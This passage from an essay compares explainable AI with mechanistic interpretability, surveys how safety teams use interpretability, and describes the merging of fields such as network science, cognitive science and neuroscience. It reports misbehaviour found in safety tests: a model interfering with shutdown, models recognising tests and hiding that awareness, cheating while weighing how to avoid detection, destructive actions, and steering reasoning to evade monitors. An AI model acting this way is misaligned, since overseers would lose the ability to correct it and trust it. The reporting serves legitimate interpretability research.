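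They consider several objections. One is that models with billions of parameters are too complex to explain this way. They reply that researchers can look for patterns that recur across many parameters instead of explaining each one. Another is that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of similar work. They reply that researchers can inspect and alter any part of an artificial network, which is impossible with a brain. They concede that mechanistic research may be too slow to keep up with new models, but hope that findings will transfer between models. They also see some benefit in the delay, because a requirement to explain models before deployment would give political institutions time to respond.

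The argument shows convincingly that attribution is not enough for safety, but it is less convincing on whether mechanistic explanation would be enough. CLIP is only one example, and the work on curve detectors did not prevent any failures. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems largely untested.

Kästner and Crook call MI and the rest of XAI complementary, and suggest that mechanistic research may be worth the resources it takes only where the stakes are high. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, which develops their proposal, even uses saliency maps to help find the parts of a network that need closer study.

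### Explanations that nobody can act on

By contrast, Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation is valuable only if the people who deal with it can understand it and act on it. By this standard, a correct account of a circuit fails if its intended users cannot act on it.

Kästner and Crook offer a partial answer, which is that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe some expert understands it, so an explanation can serve them even if they never read it. The two positions are compatible if the expert counts as the user. A safety engineer who learned about CLIP's neurons and then kept the model away from airport scanners would have acted on the explanation. But someone would have to show that such knowledge led to better decisions, and no one tested the curve-detector work that way.

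Some interpretability researchers now ask for this evidence from their own field. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines work as actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability research. Its co-authors include Mosbach, Saphra and Wiegreffe, so the request comes from people with roots in NLP interpretability as well as MI. The paper urges researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise recommends comparison with other approaches wherever MI is meant to improve safety.

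Researchers find it hard to make interpretability work actionable, even when they are trying. At the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable. However, Orgad and colleagues do not want every paper to have an immediate use. They agree with David Bau, who runs a university interpretability lab, that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. For example, knowledge of induction heads later influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of network.

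The two position papers show more agreement between XAI and MI than the audits do. Both call for evidence from realistic tasks, and both cite experiments in which simpler methods steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. They still differ on whose actions matter most. Orgad and colleagues note that in XAI, "actionable" has usually meant that a person affected by a decision can change the outcome. They extend the word to cover findings that developers use to improve a model.

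The groups do not yet share a standard of success. Most researchers in both would agree that an explanation should be faithful, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a saliency method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. The groups also differ in what they require beyond faithfulness. A circuit study could state and test every assumption Lin and Liu ask for without helping anyone make a decision. An XAI researcher could reasonably call a counterfactual explanation a success if it helped a rejected applicant get a loan, even if it revealed nothing about the model's internal mechanism.

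## How AI safety research uses mechanistic interpretability

MI and AI safety research developed with many of the same funders, training programmes and company laboratories, and they remain close. But since late 2025, MI researchers have argued publicly about how much of a network they need to understand to make it safer. Some of the best-known researchers have moved closer to everyday safety work by giving up MI's original aim of reverse engineering whole networks. Others still pursue that aim, and some hope that a general theory of deep learning will help.

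In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe scattered communities converging under the MI name, but conclude that the field has "crystallised into divergent research orientations". These statements are compatible because researchers can adopt the same label while pursuing different goals.

The survey's 27 authors illustrate the first. Saphra, Mor Geva and Hassan Sajjad come from NLP interpretability, while Yoshua Bengio and Damiano Fornasiere belong to the safety organisation LawZero. Another author, Stella Biderman, worked on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. But people with different aims can write a survey together more easily than agree on a research programme. None of the 27 lists OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer. Nanda and OpenAI's Leo Gao, who take opposite sides in the field's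 main dispute, did both comment on the project.

### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions. Researchers can combine them, and several rely on the same methods.

Pragmatic researchers pick problems that they can measure on today's models and that resemble the ones they expect in future models. They use whatever method works. In one exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. Because Marks's group knew the goal, it could tell which techniques worked. This approach offers safety teams usable tools soon, but it may not explain why a model behaves as it does.

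Some researchers have the ambitious goal of a complete causal account of how a network turns inputs into outputs. With such an account, a safety team could rule out a dangerous mechanism, whereas today it can only report that it didn't find one. Progress has been difficult even on simple mathematical tasks. In 2023, researchers explained how networks had learned group operations, such as combining two rotations. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team found that both were incomplete.

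Developmental interpretability researchers look for stages in training at which abilities and internal structures form. One of their tools, the local learning coefficient, estimates a model's effective complexity and can distinguish between two models that make equally large errors on their training data. A safety team might use a sudden change in this number as a sign that the model's internal structure has reorganised, even if its test scores have hardly changed.

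Researchers who work on "interpretability across time" also study training, but mainly to predict and prevent bad behaviour. One team found that they could use activations measured before fine-tuning to predict a model's scores on alignment tests afterwards. Another filtered material on biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to make them harmful. This second result is valuable for safety but hardly interpretability. Elsewhere in the survey, Barez and colleagues call data filtering a safety intervention rather than a tool for understanding models.

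Researchers who study introspection train a model to report on its own internals. Anyone could then question it in an ordinary chat, without special tools or access to its parameters. But a model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it computed its answer. Barez and colleagues therefore propose using self-reports to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

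Automated interpretability uses software to do much of the human analyst's work. In a typical pipeline, one language model reads texts that activate an SAE feature and describes what the feature seems to respond to. A second model uses that description to predict where the feature will activate in new text, and the description scores well if the predictions are accurate. This lets researchers examine millions of features, but a systematic mistake by the first model can affect every description it writes.

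Barez and colleagues rate the six on several dimensions, including how well each would hold up against a model that was trying to mislead its examiners:

| Orientation | Expected time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | short | high | medium |
| Ambitious | long | low | high |
| Developmental | long | low | unknown |
| Across time | medium | medium | unknown |
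| Introspective | medium | high | low |
| Automated | short | medium | low |

None of the six is rated high on both scalability and robustness to deception. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The "high" rating for ambitious work assumes that researchers achieve full understanding, but their results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

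Google DeepMind's MI team, which Nanda leads, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In late 2025 it announced that it was no longer trying to fully reverse engineer networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now chooses problems by how much they would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

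The team had hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts. They measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations while using few features. Those scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a somewhat lower error meant for their understanding of a model. They learned more from practical tests, many of which had disappointing results. They had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. SAEs also performed poorly at making models forget specific knowledge.

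Simple methods, meanwhile, did better than the team had expected. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing a series of maths problems. The researchers investigated this apparent self-preservation by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

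The team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering or measures success by reconstruction error. It has made SAE research a lower priority and now expects a stronger justification for studying very small models. But it still uses probes and steering vectors, and it still uses SAEs to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a given person or place. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but ideally for no more than two weeks before checking whether they are making progress. They develop a new method only after simpler ones have failed.

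Google DeepMind says this is no longer MI, and that the name doesn't matter. For the Gemini 3 Pro safety report, the team read transcripts from the model's training and found some cases where the model seemed to recognise a test. This was safety research by MI specialists, but it required no analysis of the model's internals. The team's goals and daily work are now closer to the rest of AI safety and further from MI as Olah first described it.

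Nanda helped build the field, so the change of mind carries weight. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview, reported that MI had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years and that Nanda now considered its most ambitious vision "probably dead". But the argument for the change depends partly on how soon results are needed. Google DeepMind wants research to produce benefits within about ten years and particularly values work that would help if AGI arrived within two to five. Someone who expected to have thirty years could reasonably put more effort into basic understanding, although the team argues that frequent practical tests would speed up that person's research too.

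### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025) replied directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, expressing a personal view rather than that of OpenAI's interpretability team. One of Gao's arguments is an analogy with fixing a computer program. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and guess at the problem from those, or use a debugger to inspect the program's whole state, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks that steering and probing are like printing values, and that full understanding would be like using a debugger.

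A second argument is that future models may differ greatly from today's, and researchers who don't know why a safety technique works can't tell when it will stop working. If they understood the mechanism well, they would have a better chance of predicting which changes to a model would break the technique.

Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious work has made little progress. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for a simple language task, such as working out whether John or Mary received the bag. It contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the feedforward layers. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

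That is a large improvement, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Gao's team trained new models with sparse connections to make their circuits easier to read, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the approach could be extended to existing models. Gao also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding devised so far. Gao thinks this gives the field room to measure progress, provided that researchers reward rigour as well as impressive-looking circuits.

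One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal was coherent, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question about the model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated the answer. A more modest goal would be to give more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do, but the commenter saw little reason to call that ambitious. The commenter still wanted ambitious projects to continue because their results might carry over better to future systems.

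Another commenter defended ambitious work by arguing that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve. Once developers train a model to satisfy a detector, the model may learn to hide what the detector looks for. Full understanding might be harder to evade, and would help developers correct the underlying problem. This is a reason to try the approach, but nobody has shown that it works for a large model.

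Google DeepMind's announcement also drew criticism. In the comments on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that a focus on impact within ten years discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these can reduce risk substantially. A third, who had been sceptical of MI for years, said the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Some safety researchers, then, never accepted that MI deserved its prominence in their field.

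Google DeepMind and Gao disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind calls ambitious research "one bet among several", and Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible. They mainly disagree about whether current projects could succeed soon enough to matter. Results on current models support Google DeepMind's position, but they can't show whether Gao is right about future models.

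### What internal analysis has added to safety assessments

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, usually published with the model. Anthropic's system cards and related reports describe several cases where researchers examined a model's internals as part of a safety assessment. Each case raises the question of whether a simpler test would have found the same thing.

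The best-known case involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a steering vector for awareness of being tested, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

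More realistic tests might have revealed the same problem, but Google DeepMind considers it very difficult to make tests realistic enough to fool capable models, at least in the long term. Ordinary testing would therefore probably have struggled to reveal what steering did. The 8% is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because steering only partially suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and can have side effects. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse. The case also supports the pragmatic side's preference for simple tools, since SAEs did no better than the steering vector.

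In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic tried a wider range of tools, including SAE features, attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another and the output) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The same audit also used a natural language autoencoder, which is described in a paper in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

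These descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. In one test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, its output never mentioned being tested, but the descriptions of its activations did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool found such awareness in test transcripts even when the model almost never expressed it, but found it less than 1% of the time in real conversations on Claude.ai. This low rate suggests that the tool does not simply produce talk of tests regardless of its input.

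Reading the model's output could not have revealed this awareness, so internal analysis had a clear advantage here. But a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong in some details, so it matters that Anthropic checked its findings with independent methods.

The same tool helped with a more ordinary fault. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the tool's descriptions led researchers to the training data responsible. Users could see this fault without special tools, and a search of the training data for English questions with foreign-language answers might also have found the cause.

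The third case concerns Anthropic's Mythos models. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the natural language autoencoder indicated that it was internally considering how to avoid detection. *Section 4a*, from an unofficial summary of that model's system card, reports that features related to rule-breaking and concealment were often active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

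Behavioural tests were enough to find the actions, but internal analysis helped to distinguish deliberate rule-breaking from honest mistakes, which need different remedies. Researchers could answer a similar question about Gemini's shutdown from the model's written reasoning, but apparently couldn't do so in the Mythos cases.

However, the evidence about awareness is less direct than it sounds. One of the Mythos Preview features was labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It might activate because the model regards its own action as wrong, or because the text it is processing is about wrongdoing. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a plausible interpretation without playing the corresponding role in the model's computation.

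Comparisons between tools are also inconclusive. In the Transformer Circuits paper, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines. But Barez and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which activation oracles gave investigating agents no clear advantage. The studies tested different tools, so both results may be right.

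Anthropic developed many of these tools and has an interest in showing that they work, so it is more significant that Google DeepMind, a competitor with little enthusiasm for SAEs, treats the Sonnet 4.5 case as a success. Even at Anthropic, analysis of the model's internals is a small part of the assessment. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, it takes up about four of the 49 pages on alignment, in the section on whether the other alignment results can be trusted. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to anything it had found inside the model.

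Internal analysis may become more important if models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. If it is, reading written reasoning, which worked well on Gemini, would be less reliable for this model.

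### Little sign of XAI

These assessments draw on XAI mainly by borrowing its calculations. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same unofficial summary as *Section 4a*, says that Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify which SAE features had a causal effect on Mythos Preview's behaviour. This method is closely related to the gradient-based attribution that XAI researchers apply to inputs. But the summary and table of contents of the September 2026 card don't mention XAI, and its section headings don't mention saliency maps, LIME, SHAP or counterfactual explanations.

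Barez and colleagues likewise keep input attribution outside their main scope because it identifies which inputs matter without showing how the model uses them. This makes sense for many safety tests. Researchers who write a blackmail scenario, for example, already know what information they gave the model. They want to know how the model interprets it, and they would learn little about that from a heat map over the words of the prompt.

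Interpretability researchers disagree about where XAI ends and MI begins. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field by an NLP researcher, lists both a 2013 attribution method that helped to improve image classifiers and the discovery of induction heads as achievements of the same field. In safety assessments, though, XAI seems to contribute mostly through mathematics that MI researchers have already adopted, and there is little evidence of direct contact between XAI researchers and the people who write system cards.

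### Funding and the science of deep learning

The pragmatic and ambitious camps also compete for staff and money. When Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority, it said SAEs were useful, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. It has urged researchers in companies and universities who share its goals to make the same change. Philanthropic totals are less informative. Coefficient Giving's total for groups working on advanced AI, for instance, doesn't show how much went to MI, let alone to either camp.

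Barez and colleagues warn that MI could draw resources away from methods that reduce harm sooner. Training one kind of interpretability tool for a nine-billion-parameter model can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the largest models are much bigger. Barez and colleagues recommend that funders estimate how much safety a large MI project would add compared with other uses of the money. This is sensible, but such an estimate would be mostly guesswork at present because researchers have rarely tested whether understanding a model makes it safer.

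MI is also moving towards a general science of deep learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that researchers are beginning to develop a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how networks train. It compares this theory to physics and MI to biology. An MI researcher might ask which attention heads make a model answer "Mary", while someone working on learning mechanics would be more likely to ask how a model's overall error falls as the model grows, or how to choose training settings for a large model from experiments on a small one.

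The paper expects the two fields to support each other. MI would gain firmer foundations. For example, if a theory predicted when networks represent concepts in the way SAEs assume, MI researchers would know when to trust SAEs. Some of them are already interested in theory. Gao lists two mathematical theories of learning and computation among the promising routes to full understanding, and developmental researchers use one of them, singular learning theory, to study stages of training.

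The link to safety is weaker here. The paper gives safety as one of three reasons to develop the theory, after scientific curiosity and the practical benefits of better training. It argues that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. But a theorist could discover an important law about training without helping anyone detect deception. Google DeepMind's researchers compare basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark", though they would welcome a complex theoretical method if it demonstrably worked.

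So far, the link between learning mechanics and MI looks more like a proposal for cooperation than a merger. The paper's 14 authors come mainly from universities and independent research institutes, and none lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. One author, Eric Michaud, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

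## Three earlier attempts to join scientific fields

Other groups of researchers have come to share a subject before, and some of their citation records cover decades. In network science, physicists moved into a subject that social scientists had studied for half a century. The founders of cognitive science tried to unite six disciplines, but psychology came to dominate their journal. Neuroscience grew out of parts of several fields, and its journals eventually formed their own citation cluster. These cases show what each outcome looks like in the data and roughly how long it took. They were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed.

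### Physicists and social networks

Social network analysis studies who is connected to whom, for instance through friendship or trade, and what effects those connections have. Borgatti and colleagues (2009) describe how researchers in the 1940s and 1950s used matrix algebra and graph theory to define social groups precisely. Others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how a team's lines of communication affected its work. Teams arranged as a star, with one person at the centre, did better than teams arranged in a circle, although the circle could in theory have finished sooner. Analysts also developed measures of centrality, which score how important a position in a network is. One of these measures, betweenness, is the usual way to find bridge authors.

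Physicists became interested in networks after Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published a paper in 1998 on "small worlds", networks in which a short chain of links connects almost any two members. By 2005 some sociologists were openly annoyed. Hargittai (2005) complained in a blog post, *Isolated social networkers*, that physicists had ignored decades of work by social scientists, and reproduced two messages from the sociologist John Scott. Scott objected to a recent book by a physicist that presented the "power law" as new. Under a power law, a few members of a network have a great many links and most have very few. Sociologists had documented such distributions for years. Scott had checked the catalogue at the physicist's university and found that its library held the journal *Social Networks*.

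Hargittai's evidence was a citation graph from a history of the field by Linton Freeman, himself a network analyst. The graph showed social network researchers as white dots and physicists as black dots, and Hargittai saw two isolated groups. Readers of the post disagreed. One saw a single connected network. Another pointed out that the physicists had few links even to one another, which suggested scattered newcomers more than a rival school. A third added that sociologists rarely cited the physicists either. The post gives no counts and the graph has no dates, so readers couldn't settle the argument from the graph. The ratio of observed to expected citations in each direction would have helped.

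One reader also defended the physicists. Herbert Simon had anticipated some of their results thirty years earlier, but this reader thought social scientists had largely ignored that work until physicists made the subject fashionable.

The physicists did take up some of the sociologists' tools. Freeman observes in *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street* that ideas usually travel from the natural sciences to the social sciences, but that centrality went the other way and came into wide use in physics and biology. The spread of the method doesn't show that the people who used it read or credited its inventors.

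The best figures are for citations in the opposite direction. In *Co-Citation of Prominent Social Network Articles in Sociology Journals*, Lazer, Mergel and Friedman (2009) took the social network articles in two leading sociology journals and listed the works that at least two of those articles cited in the same period. Works by mathematicians and physicists received none of these shared citations in 1990–92 or in 2000. In 2005 they received 37, or 23% of the total, and four of the five most cited authors were mathematicians or physicists.

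The evidence for this apparent sudden and thorough acceptance comes from only seven social network articles in 2000 and 14 in 2005. Five of the 14 appeared in a special issue on computation, which supplied 28 of the 37 citations. Lazer and colleagues therefore hesitate to predict that the pattern will last, though they report that half of the articles outside the special issue also cited at least one physicist.

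The physicists also changed which older works sociologists cited. Stanley Milgram's 1967 small-world study was missing from the earlier lists but tied for second place in 2005. Mark Granovetter's 1973 article on weak ties, the field's central work, ranked first in both the early 1990s and 2005. In the early 1990s, the shared references formed separate groups around weak ties, social exchange and centrality. By 2005, a dense core contained all the physics papers, and a few works by Granovetter, Milgram and the sociologist Ronald Burt connected it to the other references.

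Within about seven years of the 1998 paper, some sociologists had begun to build on the physicists' work. Lazer and colleagues could not tell from two sociology journals whether physicists had begun to cite sociologists, which was the subject of the original complaint. They also did not examine training, jobs or funding. This was limited mutual borrowing, well short of a merger.

### Cognitive science and its critics

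The founders of cognitive science, unlike the physicists, set out to bring disciplines together. They launched the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and incorporated a society two years later. A 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation named six contributing disciplines: psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. It also gave them a common objective, "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind". *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) describes a core group that at first consisted of AI, psychology and linguistics. Of the journal's four founders, two came from AI and two were psychologists who leaned towards AI.

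Forty years later, Rafael Núñez and colleagues asked in *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019) whether the disciplines had become one field, and answered that they had not. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, summarises their four indicators:

| Indicator | What Núñez and colleagues concluded from it |
|---|---|
| Courses that cognitive science programmes require | The field lacks coherence |
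| Subjects in which the programmes' faculty took their doctorates | The field lacks coherence |
| Affiliations of authors of 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychology dominates |
| Citation patterns of the journal in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Psychology dominates |

Anthropology had almost vanished. No doctoral programme had a faculty member trained in it, and none required a course in it.

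*Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (Leydesdorff and Goldstone, 2012) had earlier found a similar drift using a different method. It examined 904 documents that *Cognitive Science* published between 1980 and 2011 and recorded which journals they cited. It then used factor analysis to look for sets of journals that the same articles tend to cite. Each journal gets a "loading" on each set, from −1 to 1, showing how closely its citations follow that set's pattern.

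In 1985–88, *Cognitive Science* had only a weak positive loading on a set of journals about language, and negative loadings on experimental psychology and formal linguistics. In 1995–98 it had positive loadings on four of the five sets, as one would hope for an interdisciplinary journal. By 2005–08 its main loading was on cognitive psychology. Leydesdorff and Goldstone conclude that the journal had returned to psychology, but that psychology itself had become more open to neighbouring fields. On this reading, the attempt to join fields partly succeeded by changing the discipline that absorbed it.

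The evidence for this sequence is weaker than the summary suggests. The main loading in 2005–08 was 0.21, so the factor explains about 4% of the variation (0.21 squared). Leydesdorff and Goldstone could not reconcile the maps they got from several mapping programs. Goldstone was a former editor of the journal, although that would give him little reason to exaggerate its narrowing.

Gentner agrees that psychology takes up too much room. An earlier count by Gentner put psychologists at about a quarter of the journal's authors in 1978 and over half in 2008. It used only two issues from each decade, though, and the journal averaged little more than three papers an issue in the early 1980s, so the starting figure probably rests on about seven papers. Better data come from Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, who recorded the fields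 that authors listed when they submitted papers. Gentner reports these shares:

| Field listed | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |
| Sum | 124.6% | 107.5% |

Psychology's share had stopped growing, while AI's had fallen by more than half. The sums exceed 100% because an author could list more than one field, and their fall suggests that papers combining these three fields had become rarer. That would be a worse sign for integration than psychology's large share. But the table leaves out neuroscience, and authors may have begun to combine their work with that instead.

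### Did cognitive science fail?

Most of the published replies to Núñez and colleagues accept the imbalance but reject the word "failed". Gentner asked two of the founders, Donald Norman and Allan Collins, whether they had wanted a single integrated theory. Norman replied that no discipline has one, including physics. Collins had simply thought that researchers in AI, psychology and computational linguistics were working on related problems and needed a shared journal. Cooper likewise argues that many early researchers never intended to create one coherent field.

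Recollections after forty years are weak evidence of what people intended, and Collins sounded more ambitious in 1980. In an editorial that year, which Leydesdorff and Goldstone quote, he hoped that the journal would contribute to "the emergence of a substantive science of cognition". But a substantive science need not have a single theory, and in the same editorial he called cognitive science "multidisciplinary".

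Cognitive scientists at first assumed that the mind works with symbols. When researchers in the 1980s proposed neural networks as an alternative, the journal published their work, and fierce disputes led to a wider view of what a mental representation could be. Gentner's main argument, which doesn't depend on what the founders wanted, is that a field already united around one theory would have shut these researchers out. Gentner compares cognitive scientists to a group of people who speak six languages between them and have a problem to solve together. They are unlikely to invent a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others.

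This is a good defence of disagreement but a weaker defence of cognitive science as it stood in 2019, because the exchange requires several groups to keep taking part, and AI researchers were leaving. To address this, Gentner proposes, among other things, that reviewers stop demanding an experiment on people from every paper, since that demand turns away authors whose evidence is a computer simulation.

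In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, Schunn (2019) questions the citation analysis itself. Núñez and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which groups similar journals and then merges those groups into larger ones, producing a tree. Each journal can sit on only one branch, so the method has to place a journal that draws equally on psychology and linguistics with one of them, probably psychology because of its volume. Schunn also reports that *Cognitive Science*, *Cognition* and *Topics in Cognitive Science* formed an increasingly distinct group in the trees for 2000, 2007 and 2014, and moved further from traditional psychology journals. If so, the same analysis contains some evidence against absorption.

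Schunn also objects that Núñez and colleagues judged the field by a standard drawn from physics. Cognitive psychologists still argue about why people forget, a question as old as their discipline, so it seems harsh to expect agreement from a younger field built on it. Schunn thinks it sensible for departments to specialise, some in linguistics and others in neuroscience, because no department can cover everything.

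Bender found anthropology in 55 of the 442 contributions (12%) to themed collections in the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*. The journal recruits work from outside the mainstream, so this figure shows what editors can achieve deliberately but is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Bender's example of an article in *Cognitive Science* matters more for measurement. The article cited 51 sources, over half of them anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals. Classifying citations by journal would have missed nearly all of that influence.

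Other critics were even more positive about the field. In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) say cognitive science is thriving and attribute the negative verdict to the criteria used. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts the account of what happened but rejects the conclusion, arguing that a field can do well without following its founders' plan. Alaşehir's doctoral thesis, *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, compared the texts of papers and found that cognitive science engaged in a balanced way with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. However, texts can be similar without any contact between their authors, so this result and the citation results could both be right.

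Psychologists supply most of the work in one important journal, and training differs widely between departments. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether the aim was to create a single field or a meeting place for several.

AI, by contrast, emerged as a specialty in 1986–88, when the citation patterns of three AI journals converged, according to earlier work cited by Leydesdorff and Goldstone. The group now includes more than ten journals, and AI has its own departments, courses and conferences. AI and cognitive science began in much the same area, but by 2011 their reading had diverged. The journals that *Artificial Intelligence* cited most and those that *Cognitive Science* cited most formed separate networks that shared only the general journal *Science*.

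### How neuroscience appeared on the map

Rosvall and Bergstrom (2008), in *Mapping change in large networks*, found in neuroscience the consolidation that Núñez and colleagues looked for in cognitive science. They used about 35 million citations among more than 7,000 journals from 1997 to 2007. For each year, they counted citations to articles from the previous two years and excluded journals' citations of themselves.

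Their method imagines a walker who moves from journal to journal by following citations at random, and asks for the shortest way to record the route. One could give each journal its own code. But if the walker tends to stay within groups of journals, it is cheaper to give each group a separate list of short codes and note when the walker changes groups. Towns do something similar when they reuse street names. The average length of the record, in bits per step, is

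L = q·H(Q) + Σ pᵢ·H(Pᵢ)

Here q is the share of steps on which the walker changes groups, and H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to name the new group. For each group i, pᵢ is how often the record uses a code from that group's list, including the code for leaving the group, and H(Pᵢ) is the average length of a code in that list. The program tries many groupings and keeps the one with the smallest L.

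An invented example shows what this means for a merger. Take eight journals that the walker visits equally often. A single list needs 3 bits per step, because 2³ = 8. Now divide them into two groups of four:

| Steps that cross between groups | Record with two groups | Record with one group | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.34 bits | 3 bits | two fields |
| 20% | 2.98 bits | 3 bits | two fields |
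| 25% | 3.15 bits | 3 bits | one field |
| 50% | 3.88 bits | 3 bits | one field |

The two fields become one when slightly more than a fifth of the steps cross the boundary. If the journals cited one another without regard to group, 57% would cross, since each journal has four possible partners in the other group and three in its own. Two fields can therefore merge on this kind of map while their journals still cite their own group far more than the other.

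The table also shows that a small change, from 20% to 25%, can change the map. To test whether such a change was real or just noise, Rosvall and Bergstrom made about 1,000 altered copies of each year's network. In each copy, they replaced every citation count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose average was the real count. A count of 100 would usually become a number between 80 and 120, while a count of 4 could easily become 1 or 7. They then clustered every copy. A field's significantly assigned journals are the largest set of its journals that stayed together in at least 95% of the copies. A field counts as distinct if its significant journals stay apart from every other field's in at least 95% of the copies.

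The test treats citations as independent events. In practice they cluster, because one review article may cite the same journal many times, so the real noise may be larger than the test assumes.

Rosvall and Bergstrom display the results as an alluvial diagram, named after the branching channels of a river. Each year is a column of blocks, one per field, and ribbons between the columns show where the journals went. In 2001 the journals that would later make up neuroscience were in three fields:

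| Field in 2001 | Future neuroscience journals | Significantly assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular and cell biology | 102 | 84 |
| Neurology | 80 | 75 |
| Psychology | 36 | 6 |

In 2003 the map still placed 102 of these journals in molecular and cell biology, but only five of those assignments were significant. By 2005 the journals had left that field and joined neurology and part of psychology in a distinct field of neuroscience, the fifth largest in science. The number of significant assignments had fallen from 84 to five before any journal moved, an early sign of the change.

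The switch between 2003 and 2005 was abrupt, but Rosvall and Bergstrom note that the integration had been under way since the 1950s. Ties among neuroscientists therefore took about fifty years to outweigh their ties to older disciplines. The map makes the change look more sudden than it was because it assigns each journal to exactly one field. A later extension, *Mapping change in higher-order networks with multilevel and overlapping communities* (2023), allows overlapping groups and could show a journal as belonging to two fields.

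Rosvall and Bergstrom selected the journals by looking back from 2007, so their figures leave out journals that might have joined neuroscience but did not. Most of psychology remained separate. Since they measured only citations, the map can't show whether shared training, money or equipment brought the journals together.

### Matching the cases to interpretability

Each case resembles interpretability in some respects:

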